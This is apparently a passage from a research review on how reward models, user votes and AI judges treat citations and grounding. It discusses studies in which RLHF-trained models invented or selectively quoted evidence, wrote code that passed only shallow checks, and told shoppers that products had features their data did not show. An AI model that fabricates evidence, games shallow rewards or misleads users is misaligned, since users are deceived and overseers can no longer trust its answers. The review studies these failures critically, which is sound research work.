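The justification also weakens once training rewards confident wording. A model that gets a higher reward for sounding certain can learn to sound certain about everything, and readers can then learn nothing from its tone. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where the tone came from an instruction instead of the model's own uncertainty, the assertive text had more errors.

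Without any penalty for hedging, a model could avoid ever being wrong by qualifying everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalizes excessive hedging for this reason. Each description is allowed a number of uncertain phrases that grows with its length, and each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases would cut it by almost 40%. This allows occasional doubt, whereas the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested marked answers down for a single hedge.

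### Reward models that can read the documents

A reward model for cited answers can be given the retrieved documents, so it could in principle check the claims instead of relying on tone. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models this way on 1,485 pairs of answers. The pairs covered general helpfulness and safety, citations, reasoning across several documents, declining to answer when the documents are insufficient, and handling conflicting documents. Four AI judges decided which answer was better, and their choices agreed well with a human annotator's on a sample.

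The best reward model overall picked the better answer 78.3% of the time. It scored 85.9% on general helpfulness but only 68.1% on citations, where the errors included missing and excessive citations. A different model had the best citation score, 76.5%. Across all the reward models, accuracy averaged about 10 points lower on citations than on helpfulness. The citation scores do not measure citation quality alone, because the AI judges also rated how clear and accurate the answers were.

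*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious problem by rerunning the test without the documents. Accuracy should have fallen towards 50%, because nobody can tell whether an answer is faithful to documents they can't see. For four general reward models, it fell only from 67–74% to 64–70%, so most of their success on the benchmark evidently came from the answers alone.

They therefore relied more on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs that combines human annotations with deliberately altered answers. They also trained their own reward models on 4,000 pairs that put grounding first, using questions from a collection of web searches. If the documents contained the answer, the preferred reply was relevant and factually supported by them, and the rejected reply was either irrelevant or unsupported. A relevant reply drawn from the model's memory could therefore be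 rejected. If the documents lacked the answer, the preferred reply acknowledged this and the rejected one answered anyway.

| What the reward model had to choose | Four general reward models | Four trained on grounding first |
|---|---|---|
| An answer, when the documents contain one | 79–93% | 92–93% |
| A refusal, when they don't | 8–31% | 66–83% |
| The more faithful answer to a question | 71–77% | 83–87% |
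| The more faithful summary | 61–68% | 67–76% |
| The more complete summary | 70–73% | 63–67% |

Chance is 50% in every row. The general reward models recognised faithful answers fairly well, so they had learned more than style. But when the documents could not answer the question, they scored an unsupported answer above a refusal at least two-thirds of the time. This resembles the penalty for hedging, but it would do more damage in a search assistant because training against such a reward would encourage a model to answer every question, whether or not it found a source.

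The new training largely fixed the refusals but made complete summaries somewhat harder to recognise. Overall accuracy rose to 70–75%, compared with 50–60% for the general reward models, some of which had trained on hundreds of times as many comparisons. When Coman and colleagues removed both the documents and the test of factual support from the training, overall accuracy was only 52–57%. GopherCite's reward model had also learned from labels about evidence, and its scores were useful for deciding when to decline.

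However, Coman and colleagues built their training pairs from answers judged by a single AI model, DeepSeek-V3, and did not compare its labels with people's. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn to put grounding first, but it does not show that human raters would supply the comparisons needed to teach it this.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, found that the problem persists in newer open models. They tested 14 general models and several specialist reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, and most did only slightly better than chance. Much of this may be due to the scoring method. For the general models, the score was the sum of the logarithms of each token's probability, which falls with every extra token. A reply of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, scores about −6.9, while a reply of a hundred tokens,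 each with a probability of 0.8, scores about −22.3. The short reply therefore scores higher even though its wording is less predictable.

Length also interfered with the training, because a model can learn mostly about length even when the data favour the grounded reply in every pair. Franzone and colleagues built 1,220 pairs from questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, where the correct refusals were often much shorter than the unsupported answers. An 8-billion-parameter Ministral model picked the better legal reply 59.3% of the time before training on these pairs and 61.9% after. It reached 84.9% when they rewrote the refusals and rejected answers to similar lengths and added general pairs about grounding.

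Neither Coman and colleagues nor Franzone and colleagues trained a chat model with these rewards, so how the rewards would affect its answers is unknown. Jin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They had seven reward models each pick the best of 32 answers to questions that required several documents. Reward models that did better on the benchmark's reasoning pairs also tended to pick answers containing more of the correct information, with an average correlation of 0.80. Jin and colleagues did not run the same test for citations.

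## Search Arena and what people reward in cited answers

Most people who use a search assistant have no instructions and no particular reason to check its citations. Their choices between cited answers are therefore a better guide to what ordinary feedback rewards than the choices of WebGPT's and GopherCite's raters.

### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues audited citations and usefulness ratings by putting 1,450 questions to each of four engines in February and March 2023 and having 34 annotators assess the answers. The annotators rated fluency and usefulness from one to five before judging the citations, so the ratings are probably close to first impressions.

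| Engine | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat got the highest ratings for fluency and usefulness, although its citations fully supported only one statement in nine. Bing Chat had by far the most precise citations but the lowest ratings.

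The correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and precision is weak evidence because it comes from only four engines. With a sample that small, two unrelated, normally distributed measures are equally likely to have any correlation between −1 and 1, so one at least this strong would occur by chance 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost −1 to about 0. Excluding Bing Chat weakens the correlation to −0.78. The correlation between usefulness and citation recall is also weaker, at about −0.53, and the engines' usefulness ratings differ by less than a third of a point.

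The pattern also doesn't mean that people liked bad citations. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were accurate, but the answer didn't address the question, so an annotator who marked it down was right.

### Votes on search assistants

A comparison of four engines can't separate the effect of citations from everything else that differs between them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws on thousands of individual choices. They were made in a section of the public website Chatbot Arena, also called Search Arena, where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models that search the web, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Between March and May 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and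 12,652 votes on 13 models. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries. Only 19.3% of their questions asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or help with a problem.

To find out what wins votes, Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + c × d)

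As before, σ turns a gap in scores into a probability. The variable d is the scaled difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and c is the coefficient that best fits the votes. Including the models' strengths matters because a strong model might cite a lot but win for other reasons.

The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on this scale therefore wins about 58% of the time, and an answer with one unit more citations wins about 55%. The effect of citations was largest on questions that asked for analysis and was not significant on questions that asked for practical guidance, such as how to fix a bug.

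Long answers tend to contain more citations, so the effects of length and citation count on votes could be a single effect. An earlier analysis by Arena, the platform behind the site, makes this unlikely. It fitted length, citation count and the types of source cited together, using about 7,000 of the votes. Length and citation count both remained significant, but the types of source did not.

In the larger dataset, answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (a coefficient of −0.071). Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. In one case, a user who had asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages, which is a sensible preference even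 if the user never opened the link.

Votes also depend on more than citations. Models that reason before answering cited fewer sources than similar models that don't, probably because they filter out irrelevant pages. But they tended to win more often. Miroyan and colleagues also entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could not search. It lost to models with search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties, so it still won about 42% of the votes that weren't ties.

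Search Arena also reports a related test in the site's ordinary chat section, where Gemini 2.5 Pro with search competed against the same model without it. The citations were hidden so that they could not sway the vote. Across all questions the result was close to even, but on simple factual questions people preferred the version with search. People therefore reward some of what a search contributes even when they can't see any sources. But the search answers typically contained more exact dates, names and figures, and a voter may have liked the precision without knowing whether the figures were right.

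### Citations that don't support the claim

The number of citations matters less for the hypothesis than whether people reward them only when they support the claims. To test this, Miroyan and colleagues took 780 conversations, about 100 for each of eight kinds of question, and downloaded the cited pages. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers into claims, paired each claim with its citation and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels.

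The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Users seemed to reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, as they would if hardly anyone opened the links. This result also fits Nakano and colleagues' warning that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative.

On their conference poster, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users "are not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources". The evidence doesn't quite establish that. With 780 conversations, the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations each have a standard error of at least about 0.07, even if every conversation ended in a decisive vote. The difference between them then has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so the true difference could be zero, or supporting citations could count nearly twice as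 much as irrelevant ones.

Some of the citations labeled "irrelevant" pointed to pages on a loosely related subject, and others accompanied claims that differed only subtly from the page. A user who clicked on one might well have found it relevant. The result is therefore stronger evidence that users miss subtle failures of support than that they would accept a link to a random page.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. An answer with many citations may also cover more ground or contain more correct facts, and users may have voted for those qualities. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling which links people saw. Their results suggest that the mere presence of citations has some effect, though at least some people notice whether the links are relevant.

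Correlations are a bigger problem for explaining users' behaviour than for predicting what a reward model would learn, because the reward model is trained on people's choices without their reasons. If citations tend to accompany good answers in the training data, the reward model can learn to reward citations, and the policy can then add citations without improving anything else.

### Researchers' votes

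Votes from scientists look quite different. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Most of their analysis uses 20,832 votes, and the first phase relied on 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The two answers are also more alike than in Search Arena, because both models receive the same 30 passages from scientific papers and a further step removes differences in formatting.

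Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of model as Miroyan and colleagues, so the table can show both sets of results side by side. It gives each coefficient, then how often an answer with one more unit of the feature would beat another answer from an equally strong model.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
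| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%) |

(The last SciArena figure also includes contradicting citations.) Researchers barely responded to the number of citations, but they rewarded good citations about as much as they penalised bad ones. A second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time, and researchers who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

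*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers prefer fewer citations. It reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes in which both answers had citations and the researcher picked a winner. Its statistical model jointly estimates the effects of the number, diversity and age of the citations, the answer's length, and how much of its content is missing from the other answer, while allowing for differences between language models, subjects and types of question.

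They measure diversity with the Shannon index, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the papers an answer cites, where p is each paper's share of the citations. An answer that cites six papers once each has an index of log₂ 6, or 2.58. Citing each of the six twice doubles the number of citations to twelve but leaves the index at 2.58, while citing twelve papers once each raises it to 3.58. The index can therefore separate the effect of repeating sources from the effect of adding new ones.

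An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. One standard deviation more diversity made it 1.8 points more likely to win, though the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.5. By these estimates, an answer ahead by one standard deviation on both would still be less likely to win. Length and the age of the sources made no significant difference.

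Hou and colleagues found effects in the same directions in a second dataset, ResearchQA, where annotators at PhD level had compared answers from two models. Diversity had a positive effect of 11.7 points, and extra citations had a negative effect of 6.5. Annotators also took 10.1 points off answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list. With only 169 comparisons, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Length had a large positive effect here, 21.4 points, so researchers don't always ignore it.

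### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the statistics, because one analysis of SciArena's votes finds a slightly positive effect of citation count and the other finds a clearly negative one. The analyses used somewhat different sets of votes, but Hou and colleagues' controls are a likely reason for the difference. If an answer has more citations because it discusses more findings, an analysis that simply counts citations will attribute the effect of the findings to the citations. Hou and colleagues compare answers of similar length, diversity and distinct content, so they mostly measure the effect of citing the same papers more often, which could well annoy a reader.

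The controls may also overcorrect. If searching for another source leads a model to report another useful finding, Hou and colleagues' analysis counts the finding as content and the citation as clutter, even though the reader gained from both. The negative effect therefore doesn't mean that researchers would prefer a model's answers with the sources deleted.

Miroyan and colleagues use yet another citation measure, which they describe both as the number of citations and as the number of cited sources. If it counts each source once, it is closer to Hou and colleagues' diversity measure than to their total, and the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

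The search step probably matters too. Search Arena's models run their own searches, so an answer with many citations may come from a model that read more of the web. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its comparisons when it could take in more search results and 57.6% at the medium setting, but OpenAI's models showed no clear difference. In SciArena, both models get the same passages, so a high citation count isn't a sign of a more thorough search.

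Researchers are also better able to judge a citation, and so more likely to notice an unsupported claim. They know their field, and SciArena's citations give the author and year, so they may recognise a paper without opening it. Someone who asks Search Arena about a new phone sees a link to an unfamiliar site and has to click to learn more.

Differences in labelling make the comparison less exact. Zhao and colleagues merged irrelevant and contradicting citations into one group, so the penalty could come mainly from the contradictions. They also used a different language model to label the citations.

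Expertise is a plausible reason for the difference between the two sites, but no study has yet separated its effect from those of question type and site design. The cleanest test would show both groups the same answers with good, irrelevant or missing citations assigned at random.

### Judges that cannot open the sources

Developers often use language models instead of people to choose between answers, because expert votes are slow and expensive to collect. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena pairs to four language models and told them to consider accuracy and appropriate use of citations. The models saw only the question and the two answers, whereas the researchers who voted on the pairs could open the cited papers.

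The table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when each feature increased by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Feature | Researchers | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
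| Length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| Distinct content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

All four judges favoured diverse citations about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did, even though the judges couldn't check any of the citations. Three of the four also strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, ignored length but penalised extra citations heavily. A model could therefore learn quite different citation habits depending on which judge is used to train it.

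Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists of some ResearchQA answers but left the answers themselves unchanged. Wrong publication years or scrambled words in the titles made all four judges less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses so that each title linked to the wrong source reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges.

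The swapped addresses are probably the most harmful of these changes for a reader who wants to check a claim, because every link may lead to the wrong page. The judges reacted much more to damage that was visible in the text, though all four, oddly, penalised incorrect past years more than impossible future ones. Like the reward models that marked down hedged answers, these judges respond to how an answer looks in ways that only partly reflect its quality.

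### Which sentences people want cited

Neither the number of citations nor their accuracy shows whether the claims that most need citations have them. If an answer makes ten statements and properly cites nine, its citation recall is 90%, whether the uncited statement is a trivial remark or the dose of a drug.

Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked people which of two sentences should get a citation. They took sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged for problems such as vague wording, technical jargon, doubtful accuracy or an unsourced medical claim, and sorted them into eight categories. After removing broken sentences, they had judgements from 402 people on 2,596 pairs.

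People wanted citations for medical sentences more than for any other category, choosing them 57.3% of the time over jargon and 75.9% over vague statements. But the medical sentences had an advantage, because editors had tagged them specifically for lacking a source. People also chose sentences that were hard to understand over those with missing details 58% of the time. Ando and Harada suggest that readers use a source to work out what an unclear sentence means, as well as to check whether it is true.

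Eleven language models made the same choices, and their agreement with people ranged from 50.0%, which is chance, to 62.7%. The models differed most from people on three kinds of sentence:

| Kind of sentence | Chosen by people | Lowest model | Highest model | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "citation needed" on Wikipedia | 58.7% | 52.9% | 74.8% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Contains a number | 61.9% | 48.0% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
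| Names a person | 51.7% | 41.3% | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.2% |

Ando and Harada think models choose the "citation needed" sentences so often because they have learned Wikipedia's conventions from their training data. Every model chose sentences with numbers and names less often than people did. For numbers, this could be a weakness in an assistant, since a wrong figure is easy to write and hard to spot. The result for names is less worrying, because people chose those sentences barely more than half the time.

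The low overall agreement is hard to interpret. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would agree with each other. If they would agree only 65% of the time, the best models are already close to the limit.

Ando and Harada also trained five of the models on about 1,200 of the pairs using Direct Preference Optimization. Agreement with people improved by a relative 9–12% for three models and fell slightly for the other two. People's choices can therefore teach some models where to put citations, at least when people are asked only about citations. An ordinary vote between two whole answers contains much less information about any single sentence.

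### What training on the votes would reward

We can roughly estimate what training a model on these votes would do by treating the coefficients from the two sites as differences in reward. We assume that one unit means the same number of supporting or irrelevant citations, and that the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers that are otherwise alike. We set β, which controls the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to 0.1.

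If a model were trained using Search Arena's coefficients, an answer with one unit of extra irrelevant citations would rise from 50% to 94% of the output when compared with the same answer without them. If one version had extra supporting citations and the other had extra irrelevant ones, the supporting version would end up with only 55%. The model would learn to cite much more, but training would do little to make it choose citations that support its claims.

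With SciArena's coefficients, the share of answers with extra irrelevant citations would fall from 50% to 18%, and the model would choose supporting citations over irrelevant ones 96% of the time. Whether the same algorithm produces citation padding or careful citation would therefore depend on which group's votes it uses. This calculation depends on the coefficients being accurate, and a real reward model would also learn from many other features of the answers.

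The votes can influence developers even if nobody trains on them. When Arena adjusted its rankings for the number of citations, several models that had ranked apart became tied. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their Arena rank has a reason to prefer the one that cites more.

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 family of open models using questions that people had typed into Search Arena, but the dataset built from them doesn't include the votes. GPT-5 selected questions that needed a search and had long, checkable answers. An agent based on GPT-5 then searched the web and answered them, and Olmo 3 learned to imitate the results. Together with questions from other sources, this produced about 6,600 examples. The poster by Miroyan and colleagues gives Olmo 3 as an example of training that used their data, which seems to suggest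 that it was trained on the votes. That would have been more direct evidence, but the dataset contains only the questions and the agent's answers.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier project from which the developers adapted that dataset. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that researches a question and writes a long, cited answer. Its training used Search Arena's questions twice, first for imitation and then for reinforcement learning, but again without the votes. In the second stage, a language model wrote criteria for each question using search results and several of DR Tulu's attempts, and another language model scored the answers against them. The criteria can change during training to penalise new tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision.

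## The disputed experiment on whether human feedback teaches models to mislead

The votes on Search Arena and SciArena show only indirectly what a model would learn from them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training more directly. They trained models with reinforcement learning and paid people to judge answers from before and after. People approved of more answers after the training, but hardly any more were correct. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Critics later found serious problems in the code, mainly for one of the paper's two tasks.

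### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice, often with quotes from the passage. The programming task used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

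For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate human evaluators, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. But because the reward is an automatic check, the programming experiment is only loosely a test of human feedback.

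The models in both tasks had 7 billion parameters and learned from example answers before reinforcement learning. The evaluators were 35 freelancers for QuALITY and 10 students with programming experience for APPS. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written an answer.

The freelancers could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide. Reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about 15 minutes, so they could check only parts of it. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

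### More approval without more correct answers

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

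The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the later version's questions were no harder. Evaluators accepted the later version's wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS.

The overall error rate rose in every case, which general leniency by the evaluators doesn't explain. About half of the QuALITY answers were correct, so accepting more answers of every kind would have produced roughly as many new correct verdicts as new mistakes, and the error rate would have changed little. The evaluators weren't getting lazier either, since the freelancers used their full three minutes with both versions and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. The error rate rose for most individual evaluators, including nine of the ten students, though that is a small group.

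Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less, so whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing depends on the reward. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong QuALITY answers that evaluators declined to accept fell from 59% to 35%, below the 43% threshold in the opening worked example.

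### Invented and selective quotes

The QuALITY task is the part of the study that most resembles citation, because the model supports its answer with quotes from a supplied text. Wen and colleagues found that the model invented evidence before and after reinforcement learning, but more convincingly afterward. Some of the earlier inventions were nonsensical or irrelevant.

One question was why a doctor could examine Parks, an alien living on Earth, without becoming suspicious. The correct answer is that his people have almost the same anatomy as humans. Both versions of the model chose the wrong answer, that his disguise was too good, and both invented a quote from the doctor. The earlier version's quote ends in a sentence that makes no sense. The later version's quote reads like a line from the story, with the doctor patting Parks on the back and pronouncing him healthy. An evaluator rejected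 the earlier argument for lack of support but accepted the later one, saying the evidence "directly states" that the disguise was good.

In another case, the model quoted genuine text selectively. The question was whether the Belphins, who rule Earth in one story, are robots or aliens. They are robots, but the model quoted a line in which they claim to come from beyond the stars, and an evaluator accepted that as proof that they are aliens.

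GopherCite's constrained sampling would have blocked the invented quote from the doctor, since those words are not in the story, but it would have allowed the line about the Belphins. To see that the line is misleading, a person would have to know the rest of the story or find the right page in three minutes.

These are selected examples, and Wen and colleagues did not count how often each version invented or misused a quote. So although the study shows that evaluators accepted more wrong answers, it only suggests that better-written evidence was one reason. The later arguments were also more consistent, while the earlier ones sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

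### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the experiment's code, intending to build on it, and published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in the blogpost track of ICLR 2026. They reproduced the original pattern on QuALITY with the general reward model, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. The supervised model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B 88.5% of the time.

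The reason was in the code, which cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model, so the model usually got only the beginning of a long story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. The answer was no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, so the model could do little better than guess on most of them.

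The reward models received even less information: the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. So they couldn't check whether a quote was genuine or whether the rest of the story contradicted it, but they could reward an argument for sounding like the ones people tend to accept.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the inputs to the model being trained, which did get part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

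Because of both faults, training could hardly improve the answers but could still improve the arguments for them. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the set-up pushed the model towards persuasion in a way that ordinary training would not. They accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly normal training produces that behaviour.

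The control with correctness as the reward helps separate the two faults. Accuracy on QuALITY improved in that run, even though nothing in the paper suggests the model had longer passages. The shortened passages therefore probably didn't make learning impossible, and the reward models' inability to check answers must have mattered too.

### The corrected experiment

Chandna and colleagues then reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 could not take in text that long, so they replaced it with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas in the original experiment it chose first. The new prompts described a check that marks each quote as verified if it matches the story word for word, and unverified otherwise.

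Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so higher scores now went with better answers on this task. This agrees with the results for GopherCite, whose reward model also had evidence to judge.

Because the rerun changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues tried another version with the new model and prompts but without the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full stories accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, even though this version had both of the original faults. This casts doubt on their statement that the faults entirely explain the original pattern, since the choice of model or the wording of the prompts evidently made a difference too.

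They count training as having gone wrong only if the reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues also worried about cases where people approve of more answers while accuracy stays the same. In the version without full stories, a model whose accuracy stayed at chance could still have become more persuasive, and only a test with people would reveal it.

Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's wrong answers were. But a rough calculation suggests that even if they were as convincing as those produced after the flawed training, users would be misled slightly less often than before any reinforcement learning, though the remaining errors would be harder to spot. If about half of the original model's answers were wrong and evaluators accepted 46.7% of those, then about 23 in every 100 answers were both wrong and accepted. The flawed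 training raised this to about 35. The corrected model gets 28 in 100 answers wrong, so if evaluators accepted 70.2% of those, the figure would be about 20.

They did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point rise. That model also lacked the passages, so they expect the same problem there. It was trained on the verdicts of people who didn't have the full stories either, but who had other help, including a tool that confirmed which quotes were genuine. The reward model did not have that information.

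### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the version that Chandna and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They describe the flaws in the reward models as part of the design, and the experiment as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers deliberately train under flawed conditions to study a problem. They did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception, so they still regard the behaviour as unintended.

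They also defend both choices as realistic. Leaving the passage out of the reward model's input was meant to represent real raters, who often lack the time to check a long article. They add that shortening long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can.

The argument about raters is reasonable for search assistants, where few users look at the cited pages. A reward model trained on those users' votes without access to the pages would be much like the one in the experiment. The argument describes the paper's own evaluators less well, since they had the passage and some time to consult it.

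The shortened passages are harder to defend as normal practice. They resemble a search that fails to find the right page, but real searches don't fail for seven out of eight questions. The paper had also presented its methods as standard and innocuous, in contrast to earlier studies that induced deception on purpose. Calling the experiment a model organism weakens that contrast.

### What survives for each task

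The human results on QuALITY still stand, because Chandna and colleagues dispute how the model was trained, not the evaluators' verdicts. If a model usually lacks the evidence it needs and the reward model can't check its answers, training can make its wrong answers more convincing to people who have the evidence but little time to read it. The experiment no longer supports the stronger claim that this is the usual result of RLHF, because training made the answers more accurate when the model and the reward model could read the whole story.

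The programming result is more credible, though that experiment also had flaws. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, which would be harder to evaluate. They didn't rerun this experiment, and in the LessWrong version they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

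The later model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the later model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

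The reward on APPS made this likely, because it required a program to pass only two easy tests. The result is good evidence that training against a shallow check can produce work that also gets past people who check in a similar way. A reward for citations would have the same problem if it only checked that a link exists or that the page is on the right subject. The APPS result can't show whether people's preferences would create such a reward, because the APPS reward didn't use human preferences.

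### A measure of indifference to truth

A model can make an unsupported claim because it has misread its source, or because it has learned to say something pleasing whatever the source contains. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these cases in *Machine Bullshit*. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth.

Their Bullshit Index compares a model's claims with its internal estimate of the facts. To get the estimate, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability p that it gives to "true". They then record whether it asserts the statement (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0) when it talks to a user. The index is

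1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also asserts the third, the index rises to about 0.35. If it asserts only the statements at 0.9 and 0.1, the correlation is zero and the index is 1. A model that consistently asserted what it rated false would score close to 0, since a systematic liar has to keep track of the truth. For that reason, the sign of r matters as well as the index.

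Liang and colleagues applied this to a simulated shopping assistant based on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The assistant has a table of product features, and the user can see only the prices. The index rose from 0.379 before reinforcement learning to 0.665 after it. They also recorded how often the 8-billion-parameter model told users that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted:

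| The table's entry for the feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last two rows are failures of grounding, because the assistant had the table in its input. In one example, a customer wants a television with an OLED screen. Before training, the assistant says the table does not specify the screen type for two of the three models. After training, it suggests that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. The multiple-choice answers suggest that the model could still identify what the table contained, so the training seems to have changed whether it reported the facts more than its ability to identify them.

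The "human feedback" in this experiment came from another language model. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had trained the assistants earlier, in *RLHS*, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to play the customer and choose between conversations. This simulated customer could not see the product features and chose before finding out whether the purchase was any good. Like the reward models for QuALITY, it could not check what the assistant wrote.

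*RLHS* also tested a remedy, revealing the outcome before asking for a verdict. The assistant then learned to admit when no product met the customer's requirement. In a study with 200 people, participants at first rated the ordinary, misleading assistant and the one trained with outcomes almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their purchase had the feature they needed, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. For a cited answer, the equivalent would be to show raters whether each cited page supports its claim before they vote.

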